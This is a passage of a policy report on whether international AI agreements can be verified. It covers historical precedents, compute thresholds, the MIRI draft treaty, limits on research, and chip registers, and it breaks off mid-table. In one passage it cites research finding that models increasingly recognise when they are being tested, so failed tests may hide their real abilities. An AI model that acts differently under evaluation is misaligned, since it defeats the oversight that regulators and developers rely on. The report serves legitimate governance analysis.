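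The governments had not agreed on what counted as a test either. During the moratorium, American laboratories carried out several dozen experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive. US officials did not count these as tests, but the Soviets, who did not know about them, might have disagreed.

Pressure to resume testing started early. In 1959 Time reported that Eisenhower had extended the American suspension by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. The suspension was hampering their research on compact weapons. At the end of that year he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. In March 1960 the Soviets proposed a voluntary moratorium on all major tests, and the West refused to agree without adequate detection controls, according to Time's *World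 Test Ban Chronology*. The United States was still refraining from tests but would not commit to continuing to do so.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever, of about 50 megatons. Khrushchev blamed the Soviet tests on Western threats of war over his proposal for a German peace treaty, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. His explanation was self-serving, but the Berlin crisis plausibly played a part, because East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall less than three weeks before the tests resumed. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* also blames the weapons establishments, which had pushed for testing throughout.

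Better detection would probably not have saved the moratorium, because the Soviets left it openly. Monitoring the test sites might still have helped, though. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their government was still observing the moratorium. A party to an AI agreement could likewise prepare during a pause on large training runs by buying chips and building data centers.

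The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992 lasted much longer with no more inspection. They covered tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on battlefields or at sea. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and take tactical weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed Gorbachev's pledges for Russia and somewhat expanded them in January 1992, as Corin recounts in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*.

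Each president announced his own reductions, and neither gave the other a right to check them. The presidents could move quickly because few people were involved. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, describe small teams on both sides and report that the Americans kept even the State Department out until the last moment.

Tactical nuclear weapons had left every former Soviet republic except Russia by May 1992, and Bush declared the American withdrawal complete that July. It is much less certain what happened to the Russian warheads afterward. US officials have accused Russia of keeping some ground-force warheads that it had promised to eliminate, which Russia denies. Outsiders can often tell that a ship no longer carries nuclear weapons or that a base has closed, but it is much harder to tell whether a stored warhead was ever dismantled. The United States also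 kept some warheads in storage, including those for its sea-launched cruise missiles. Bush had promised only to take these off the ships, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010.

According to Sokov and Potter, Moscow responded favorably for much the same reasons that Washington had acted. A chief concern was control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the Soviet Union broke up. Soviet leaders therefore had a strong reason to withdraw these weapons whatever the Americans did, and Bush's announcement made it easier to do so without appearing weak. Neither side needed to trust the other much, because each was mostly doing what it already wanted to do.

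### Two promises by scientists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a laboratory might put genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that could infect people. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. The participants matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment, recommended using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and still ruled out the most dangerous work.

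At first, only other scientists could check who was complying. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. Each institution had to set up a committee to review experiments. Private companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to follow the rules.

Nobody is known to have broken the original pause, but a few researchers violated the guidelines. In 1977 it emerged that a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but they had to explain themselves to a Senate committee. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles lost several federal grants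 after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant genes in 1980 without his university's approval.

Scientists complied partly because the demand was modest. The pause lasted months, few laboratories could do the work, and little commercial money was at stake. They also thought the alternative looked worse, since Congress was considering legislation and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up Harvard's experiments for months. When the feared accidents did not happen, the NIH relaxed its rules, which made them even easier to follow.

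Forty years after Asilomar, scientists tried a similar approach to editing the genes of human embryos, which makes changes that the resulting children could pass on. The science academies of the United States, China and Britain organized a summit in Washington in December 2015. Its organizers declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to produce a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. They did not assign anyone to judge whether either condition had been met, or to look for clinics that went ahead.

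In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese ministry rules from 2003 prohibited this but carried no serious penalty. Investigators later found that he had forged an ethics review. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and some had advised him against them, but none alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practicing medicine illegally.

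Funding explains some of the difference from Asilomar. He raised his own money, so he didn't need approval from any funder who cared about the summit statement. The technique had also become cheap enough for one determined person with a small team to use. He could also expect fame for being first, which the statement did nothing to reduce.

### Missile exports and commercial hacking

Seven industrial democracies created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. It is a set of shared guidelines, not a treaty, and each member applies them through its own export licensing. Members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, roughly the capacity needed to deliver a simple nuclear warhead. The regime has since grown to 35 countries. China is not a member but has said it will follow the guidelines.

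No inspector checks what members export. Instead, members tell each other which export licenses they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply go to another member, and their intelligence services look for suspicious shipments. The agreement's numerical limits also help with detection. If a country flies a missile 600 kilometers, foreign radars and satellites can estimate its range, and analysts can begin asking who supplied the parts.

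The Missile Technology Control Regime helped stop Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq, after Western suppliers withdrew and the United States pressured Argentina. The regime had much less effect on countries that could buy from other suppliers. North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran and others, and the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 and 1993 over transfers of missile technology to Pakistan. Voluntary supplier controls work best while the members are the only suppliers, and such controls give other countries a reason to build their own industry.

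Members also interpret the guidelines for themselves. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat many large, slower drones more leniently, because it wanted to sell them. Other members could object but could not overrule the decision.

The US-China pledge of September 2015 is a closer precedent for the understandings that Trump and Xi reached in 2026. President Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking that stole trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not prohibit ordinary espionage. The two leaders also set up a dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline.

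Neither government could inspect the other's hackers, but victims could look for evidence on their own networks, and private security firms did this for many clients at once. But finding Chinese malware at an American drug company proved only part of a violation. An investigator also had to show that the Chinese government had supported the theft and meant it to help Chinese companies compete, and the evidence for that would be in Chinese government files.

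The evidence on compliance is mixed. The security firm CrowdStrike reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies beginning the day after the announcement. But in June 2016 another firm, FireEye, found that successful intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was acting well outside the limits of the agreement. The next month US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long hacking campaign that they linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

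It is hard to credit the pledge with the decline in FireEye's figures, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and pursuing corruption within them. Washington was also preparing sanctions just before the 2015 summit. China may have agreed to stop something it already had reasons to curb. Some of the hacking may also have moved from the military to better-hidden hackers at the Ministry of State Security, in which case the count of detected intrusions would overstate the decline in hacking.

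### A binding treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention helps show whether the informal promises above would have worked if they had been legally binding. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, legally binds its parties never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. This duty is broader than any of those promises, but the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

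The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded at about the time of the treaty, and the program as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The next year the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, but many scientists found the Soviet explanation believable.

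It took defectors to reveal the scale of the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Researchers who then visited Sverdlovsk mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the facility.

The Soviets ran little risk of exposure, because a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but some Soviet officials believed he had only hidden it, which gave them another reason to keep their own. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to show them they were wrong. Verification would therefore have helped the United States as well as constraining the Soviet Union.

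Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The U.S. government argued that inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose American companies' secrets and biodefense work. AI companies and defense ministries can make the same objections to inspections of data centers.

### What statistical studies of treaties have found

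The largest attempt to measure whether treaties work appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. Steven Hoffman, who led it, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years. They found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects quantitatively, but only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. His co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that those 82 studies covered 53 treaties.

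The studies measured different things, such as child labor and trade flows, so the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value near zero means the study could not distinguish the effect from chance. They then pooled the results by field.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, says that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or have not been rigorously studied. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, with studies linking it to worse human rights practices and more child labor. The researchers suggest that repressive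 governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

The comparison that matters most for designing an AI agreement covered treaties outside trade and finance. The researchers compared those with and without mechanisms for complaints, enforcement, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. The researchers had said in a protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, that they would compare results by field and by enforcement mechanism, so they are less likely to have chosen these comparisons after seeing the data.

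The apparent failure of oversight and transparency clauses is better read as a sign that monitoring changes little if a violator expects no consequences than as a case against verification. The four categories do not separate on-site inspections from weaker measures such as reports to a committee, which a government can easily ignore. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the US-Soviet nuclear treaties that relied most heavily on inspection. Enforcement itself depends on somebody finding a violation first.

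As with the White House commitments, the parties most likely to join a treaty may be those that already intended to comply. Political scientists debated this problem in 2005, using the example of an International Monetary Fund rule under which members give up certain restrictions on currency payments. Jana von Stein argued that earlier research had mostly measured which countries chose to accept the rule, rather than the rule's effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to her, agreed that this bias was real but disputed her method. It argued that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain their behavior afterward.

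The dispute was about finance, the area where the 2022 review found that treaties work, so selection may explain part of that success. It may also explain part of the result on enforcement clauses, because governments that accept penalties may be those that never expect to face them.

The z-statistic also has a weakness, because its size depends on how much data a study had. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is about a tenth of what it would be with 100, so the same real effect gives a z-statistic ten times as large. Trade economists usually have plenty of data, but researchers on security treaties often study rare events in a few dozen countries, so a useful security treaty could easily look like a failure.

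Two other findings bear on the choice of legal form. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups did better, and Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries. Studies also found larger effects when a treaty was signed than when it was ratified or took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations may change behavior through contact and attention. If so, informal agreements could provide some of the same benefit, but the review did not test that. Another possible explanation is that governments sign treaties when they are already changing course.

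### Whether informal agreements harden into law

Binding measures followed several of the earlier voluntary agreements, but they rarely came about in the way implied by supporters of non-binding AI declarations, who often describe these declarations as a first step toward binding rules.

| Informal commitment | Binding rule that followed | What led to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | The moratorium's collapse, new tests and public alarm over fallout |
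| Asilomar recommendations, 1975 | Conditions on NIH grants; no general US law | A government funder adopted the scientists' plan |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Members' export laws, and US sanctions from 1990; no treaty | Each government used its own licensing system |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | None | |
| US-China hacking pledge, 2015 | None; G20 leaders repeated the promise that November | |
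| Gene-editing summit statement, 2015 | Chinese criminal law against implanting edited embryos, from March 2021 | The births that the statement was meant to prevent |

Only the test moratorium led to a treaty, and only after it had failed. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes the negotiations to public concern about fallout after testing resumed. The moratorium probably helped too, because it kept diplomats and scientists working on a ban for almost three years and showed that the powers could stop testing. But the treaty banned only the tests that each side could already detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections.

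National law was the more common result. A legislature or a funding agency can give an international promise legal force at home without waiting for other governments, as the NIH did after Asilomar. But the rule applies only within that country or, for the NIH, only to the laboratories it funded.

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, describe binding and non-binding rules as possible alternatives, complements or antagonists. The first-step argument assumes that they are complements. The nuclear initiatives look more like an alternative, because the two governments got most of what they wanted without a treaty and then never wrote one. Voluntary rules can also make binding law harder to pass. Once the NIH guidelines were working, supporters of a general US statute on recombinant DNA found it harder to argue for one, and none of the bills passed. A company that has signed a voluntary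 AI accord can likewise tell legislators that a law is unnecessary.

### When voluntary restraint held

In the promises that lasted, the parties usually gave up something they did not much want. Gorbachev wanted his tactical nuclear weapons out of unstable republics, and scientists in 1975 could postpone a few experiments without losing their careers. This condition is mostly missing for AI at present, as Anthropic's rewritten safety policy and Trump's reluctance to share access suggest. Both governments might still want restraint on narrower matters, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, where each would gain even if the other cheated a little.

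Agreements also held up better when outsiders could detect a breach. Foreign instruments could detect a large atmospheric nuclear test, but not a forged ethics form or a disguised fermenter. AI falls somewhere between these cases, because a large data center is easier to detect than what its chips are computing.

A third party could make up for weak promises if it controlled something that everyone needed. NIH funding gave it this leverage over recombinant DNA research, and Western suppliers had it over the Condor II missile program because they made the components. Advanced AI chips might provide similar leverage, although experience with the Missile Technology Control Regime suggests that it will weaken as China builds up its own chip industry.

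The number of parties also matters. Bush and Gorbachev could complete their exchange in eight days because only two governments had to act, whereas the gene-editing statement had to restrain every capable clinic in the world. A small group of companies, mostly in two countries, makes the most advanced AI models, so an agreement limited to those models would need few parties at first, though better algorithms will erode that advantage.

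Even under good conditions, an informal promise may hold for only a few years. The test moratorium lasted less than three years, and American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking pledge after about as long. Negotiators in Geneva used the moratorium to work on detection, but they had no agreement on inspections when testing resumed. If Washington and Beijing agree on a voluntary limit for AI, they would be wise to start negotiating verification immediately, while both are still complying.

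## Writing a limit on AI that can be measured

In Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, an aim few governments would reject. Suppose a treaty used exactly those words, and a company let a model write and run code overnight while an engineer read a summary in the morning. One government considers this human control because the engineer can switch the system off. Another disagrees because nobody approved the individual steps. Inspectors with full access to the building could not settle the dispute, because it is about what "control" means rather than what happened.

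Defining "control" would help, but probably not enough. If it means that people could stop the system whenever they chose, inspectors would have to judge what would happen in situations that have not yet occurred.

Drafters who cannot directly measure what they want to limit look for a measurable proxy. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap was meant to hinder the development of more destructive warheads, but it applied to explosive yield, which foreign seismologists could estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites that cap as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI training.

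### What five proxies measure and miss

| Proxy | What a verifier measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Total FLOP that went into a model | Better algorithms, and computing done after training |
| Cluster size | Number and speed of the chips connected to each other | What the chips are doing, and small clusters that work together |
| Evaluated capability | Scores on tests of, say, hacking or biology | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal, and models that nobody submits |
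| Type of use | What operators do with a model, such as choosing military targets | Development of more dangerous models, and hidden changes of use |
| Research activity | Which methods people or AI systems are working on | Small projects and unrecorded ideas |

Capability is closest to what most governments worry about, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit it directly. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a capability limit would often take effect only once the dangerous model existed. Tests can show that a model is able to hack, but they can't reliably show that it isn't, because a model that fails may only have lacked the right prompt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and that no current method can establish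 an upper limit on a model's abilities.

A rule on how AI is used works well for promises such as keeping humans involved in military decisions, and it leaves developers free to train what they like. But an operator can switch a model to a different use within minutes, and the evidence of the switch stays on the operator's own computers.

Inspectors can assess compute before a training run ends, from the number of chips and the time available. But compute is a crude measure of danger, because a very large model for predicting the weather could exceed a limit without threatening anyone, while a smaller model with better training data could be dangerous and stay below it.

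### Turning a compute limit into a number of chips

Researchers usually write the approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With the smaller number, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues report.

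Using the larger number for N gives 6 × 10^25. If a treaty set a limit of 10^25 without defining N as the parameters in use, two governments could disagree in good faith about whether DeepSeek-V3 had exceeded it.

Inspectors are more likely to see chips than parameters, so they need to convert the limit into a number of chips. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days.

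These figures assume that every chip works on this one run day and night, that the developer uses 16-bit numbers and that the first attempt succeeds. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of peak speed, or about 10^15 useful FLOP per second per chip, so 10,000 chips would finish in 116 days. A verifier trying to rule out a violation should use the faster figure, because otherwise a skilled developer could finish a prohibited run sooner than the verifier thought possible.

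Negotiators must also agree on how to count 8-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count each one as a full operation, so that a developer cannot fit a larger run under the limit by switching to lower precision.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Two laws already contain a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish information about these models on release and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

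Neither law bans training a model, whatever its size. If legislators set the number badly, some companies do unnecessary paperwork and others escape paperwork they should do. The stakes are higher in proposals for international agreements, several of which would ban training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found that only four named a number.

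| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Effect above the threshold | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | Notification, testing and risk reduction | 3,200 |
| California SB 53, in force | 10^26 | Public disclosure and incident reports | 32,000 |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring | 3 |
| Same draft | 10^24 | Ban | 320 |
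| Proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | 3,200 |
| Proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 10^25 | License required | 3,200 |
| Same proposals | 10^27 | Ban | 320,000 |

The thresholds for the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because their authors disagree about how much danger to accept. Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, and therefore cluster size. Miotti and colleagues would require a license above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100 H100s, and Aguirre would require one above 10^18, or roughly 1,000 H100s. Each would ban clusters a hundred times faster than its licensing threshold.

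### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI closer to 10 percent, and they argue that this would also justify a halt.

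The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft creates a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the numerical limits without authorization is aiming for superintelligence. Verifiers then have to establish only how much compute the developer used, not what the developer intended.

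The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would be free of oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because anyone can download many of these and build on them.

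The authors deliberately set the ban's threshold below the size of leading models in 2025, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model and they would rather stop too early than too late. They also wanted to allow for improvements in algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train larger successors, except under exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

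A limit on training would have little effect if anyone could own a large unmonitored cluster. The draft therefore requires governments to register every set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed and to place it in a declared, monitored data center. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100, so the rule also covers other makes of chip. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. These chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

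It would affect universities and small companies, though, and some might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. The authors also acknowledge more serious drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of better models, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its powers to monitor chips and researchers, though the authors think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more. A government that considers superintelligence distant or manageable has little reason to accept these drawbacks, and the draft's design can do little to change that.

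A more technical problem is that a site large enough to break the limit may be too small to find. A thousand H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, would complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether investigators could find a site of that size, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection from open sources gets much worse below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 600 times the registration threshold.

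The same thousand chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits much more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit for its wider safety margin, and their plan depends on police work, informants and intelligence agencies to find the small sites.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, according to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the MIRI draft uses. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years and 4 × 10^23 in five. To keep covering the same capability, governments would have to lower a ban's threshold from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in a little over four years, and three H100s could do that much computation in 90 days.

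Progress is not this smooth. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Small developers may also gain less than the average suggests. According to Scher, Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A verifier should use the threefold figure as a rough guide to how often to review a threshold, not as the basis for an automatic schedule.

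Developers are also doing more of their training after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to build its R1 reasoning model from V3. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10^24 for V3. Both figures are rounded, but even if the real difference were only a quarter as large, the extra training would exceed the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models.

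xAI's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training. Later that year Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less training compute in total than the older and generally weaker GPT-4.5. A regulator who ranked those two models by training compute would have placed the weaker one higher.

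The EU and California both count later training toward their thresholds. That works when one company does all the training, but a second company can start from a model it downloaded. The draft addresses this problem with a lower limit for existing models, so a verifier must detect runs a tenth the size of those the main ban covers.

A training limit also leaves out the compute used to run a model after it is trained. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token if it has 100 billion active parameters. If it reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering instead of 100, it uses a hundred times as much compute and may solve harder problems, but its training total does not change. Developers have relied heavily on this method since OpenAI introduced its o-series of reasoning models in 2024. A limit on cluster size restricts it to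 some extent, because a small cluster can run only so many long computations at once. Beyond that, inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing.

Copying a model's weights requires no new training. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of its ability with relatively little compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data as part of training compute. But if a developer collects answers from a rival's public service, the rival's chips generated them, and the developer's own records may show only a modest training run.

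Lawmakers and drafters have proposed several remedies, including changing the threshold, which the European Commission has the power to do. From 2027, a California state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. This process is quick enough to respond to a new algorithm, but either country could keep an outdated limit in place.

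Drafters can also add a second test to a compute threshold. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A second test covers some models that the threshold misses, but it relies on officials' judgment. Within one country, a court can settle disputes over that judgment, but a government may not accept the judgment of a rival's officials.

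Lowering the threshold works only up to a point, because each reduction brings smaller and harder-to-find sites under the rule. Low-bandwidth training adds to the problem by letting developers spread a run over many sites. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research that makes thresholds outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of such restrictions as a question for future work, so a research ban might not hold a threshold steady.

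### Verifying limits on research

The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that helps developers evade monitoring. It would also restrict work on better AI chips. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would remain unrestricted unless they advanced general capabilities.

The boundary is vague, like "human control". A method for training a drug-discovery model more efficiently might work just as well for a chatbot, and its inventor may not know. The draft leaves such cases to a technical body. Its list of approved methods is easier to apply, because an inspector can compare the code of a proposed training run with the list without judging what the researchers intended.

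In his 2026 paper, Scher asks how governments could detect banned research, but leaves open which research to ban. The main difficulty is that research needs much less hardware than a large training run. He cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100-equivalents is half the size at which the draft starts registering clusters, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the compute at which it starts monitoring runs. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

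Chips are also easier to track than research ideas because they require factories and leave shipping records and electricity bills. An idea can be sent in an email, and if a laboratory stops publishing, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has stopped the research.

Some features of AI research make verification easier. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the best models eventually need more chips. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. He expects criminal penalties to cut total effort on advanced AI research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

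Automation could remove the advantage of having few people to watch. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A government could then run a secret project with chips, a copied model and very few employees who might reveal it. The 2025 draft rested partly on the judgment that models existing in August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If that is no longer true when negotiations begin, inspectors will have to monitor what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

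Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and ranks them informally. Those he considers most useful depend on whom the verifier suspects:

- To find a secret project, he favors whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. US securities regulators offer informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties they collect, and he suggests a similar reward for people who report hidden AI research, with asylum for their families.
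- At a known AI company, automated tools could search code and experiment logs for banned work and report only what concerns the agreement. Inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and had not tricked the tool.
- At a monitored data center, inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code of training runs. A secret group might invent something on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it used a large declared cluster to apply the invention.

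The last of these seems the most promising for a treaty, because it makes a secret discovery less useful even when nobody detects the research. It fails if the group also has a large hidden cluster, and Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge.

Many of the other mechanisms would intrude on researchers' lives. They include monitoring software on work devices, interviews by foreign officials and polygraph tests, whose reliability scientists have not established. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. On this evidence, countries could make a large program risky to hide but could not give each other much assurance that no small one exists.

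### Which kinds of agreement can be verified

Governments might agree on things other than a limit on training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) assesses whether states could verify five families of AI agreements immediately or after five years of serious effort. It splits the fifth family, regulation, into data centers and weapons.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
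| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work together toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect dangerous computations and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centers | Limit what their chips may compute | No | Yes |
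| Regulate weapons | Limit AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers face political limits because the sender cannot be sure how the recipient will use what it gets. A state that sends chips abroad has to decide whether it could tolerate their misuse. Pooling is easier because a shared institution normally lets its members see where their contributions went.

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the "yes" for data centers depends on governments paying for new verification equipment and letting each other inspect it. But the researchers made the problem harder for themselves in some ways by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. Aaron Scher co-wrote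 the report, so its optimistic findings are not fully independent support for the MIRI draft.

The ratings are discouraging for the subjects the United States and China have chosen so far. Keeping humans involved in military decisions falls under weapons regulation, where Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years. Much of the evidence would be inside mobile devices that no military wants a rival to examine. A limit on training in data centers is rated "no" today but has much better prospects, provided the verifier knows where the chips are.

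## Registering AI chips and confirming where they are

A chip register lists each AI chip's serial number, owner and location. Mobile networks use a similar list to block stolen phones, checking each handset's identity number against it. The United States has no such register for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has license applications and shipping declarations, which record what left the country and who was supposed to receive it.

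Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that BIS set up a central register. They focus on export controls but think the same methods could later help verify an international agreement.

### Five entries for every chip

If a cloud company in Malaysia bought a thousand Nvidia chips, a complete register would need to record each chip at five points in its life.

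| Step | Who would hold the data | How the record can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
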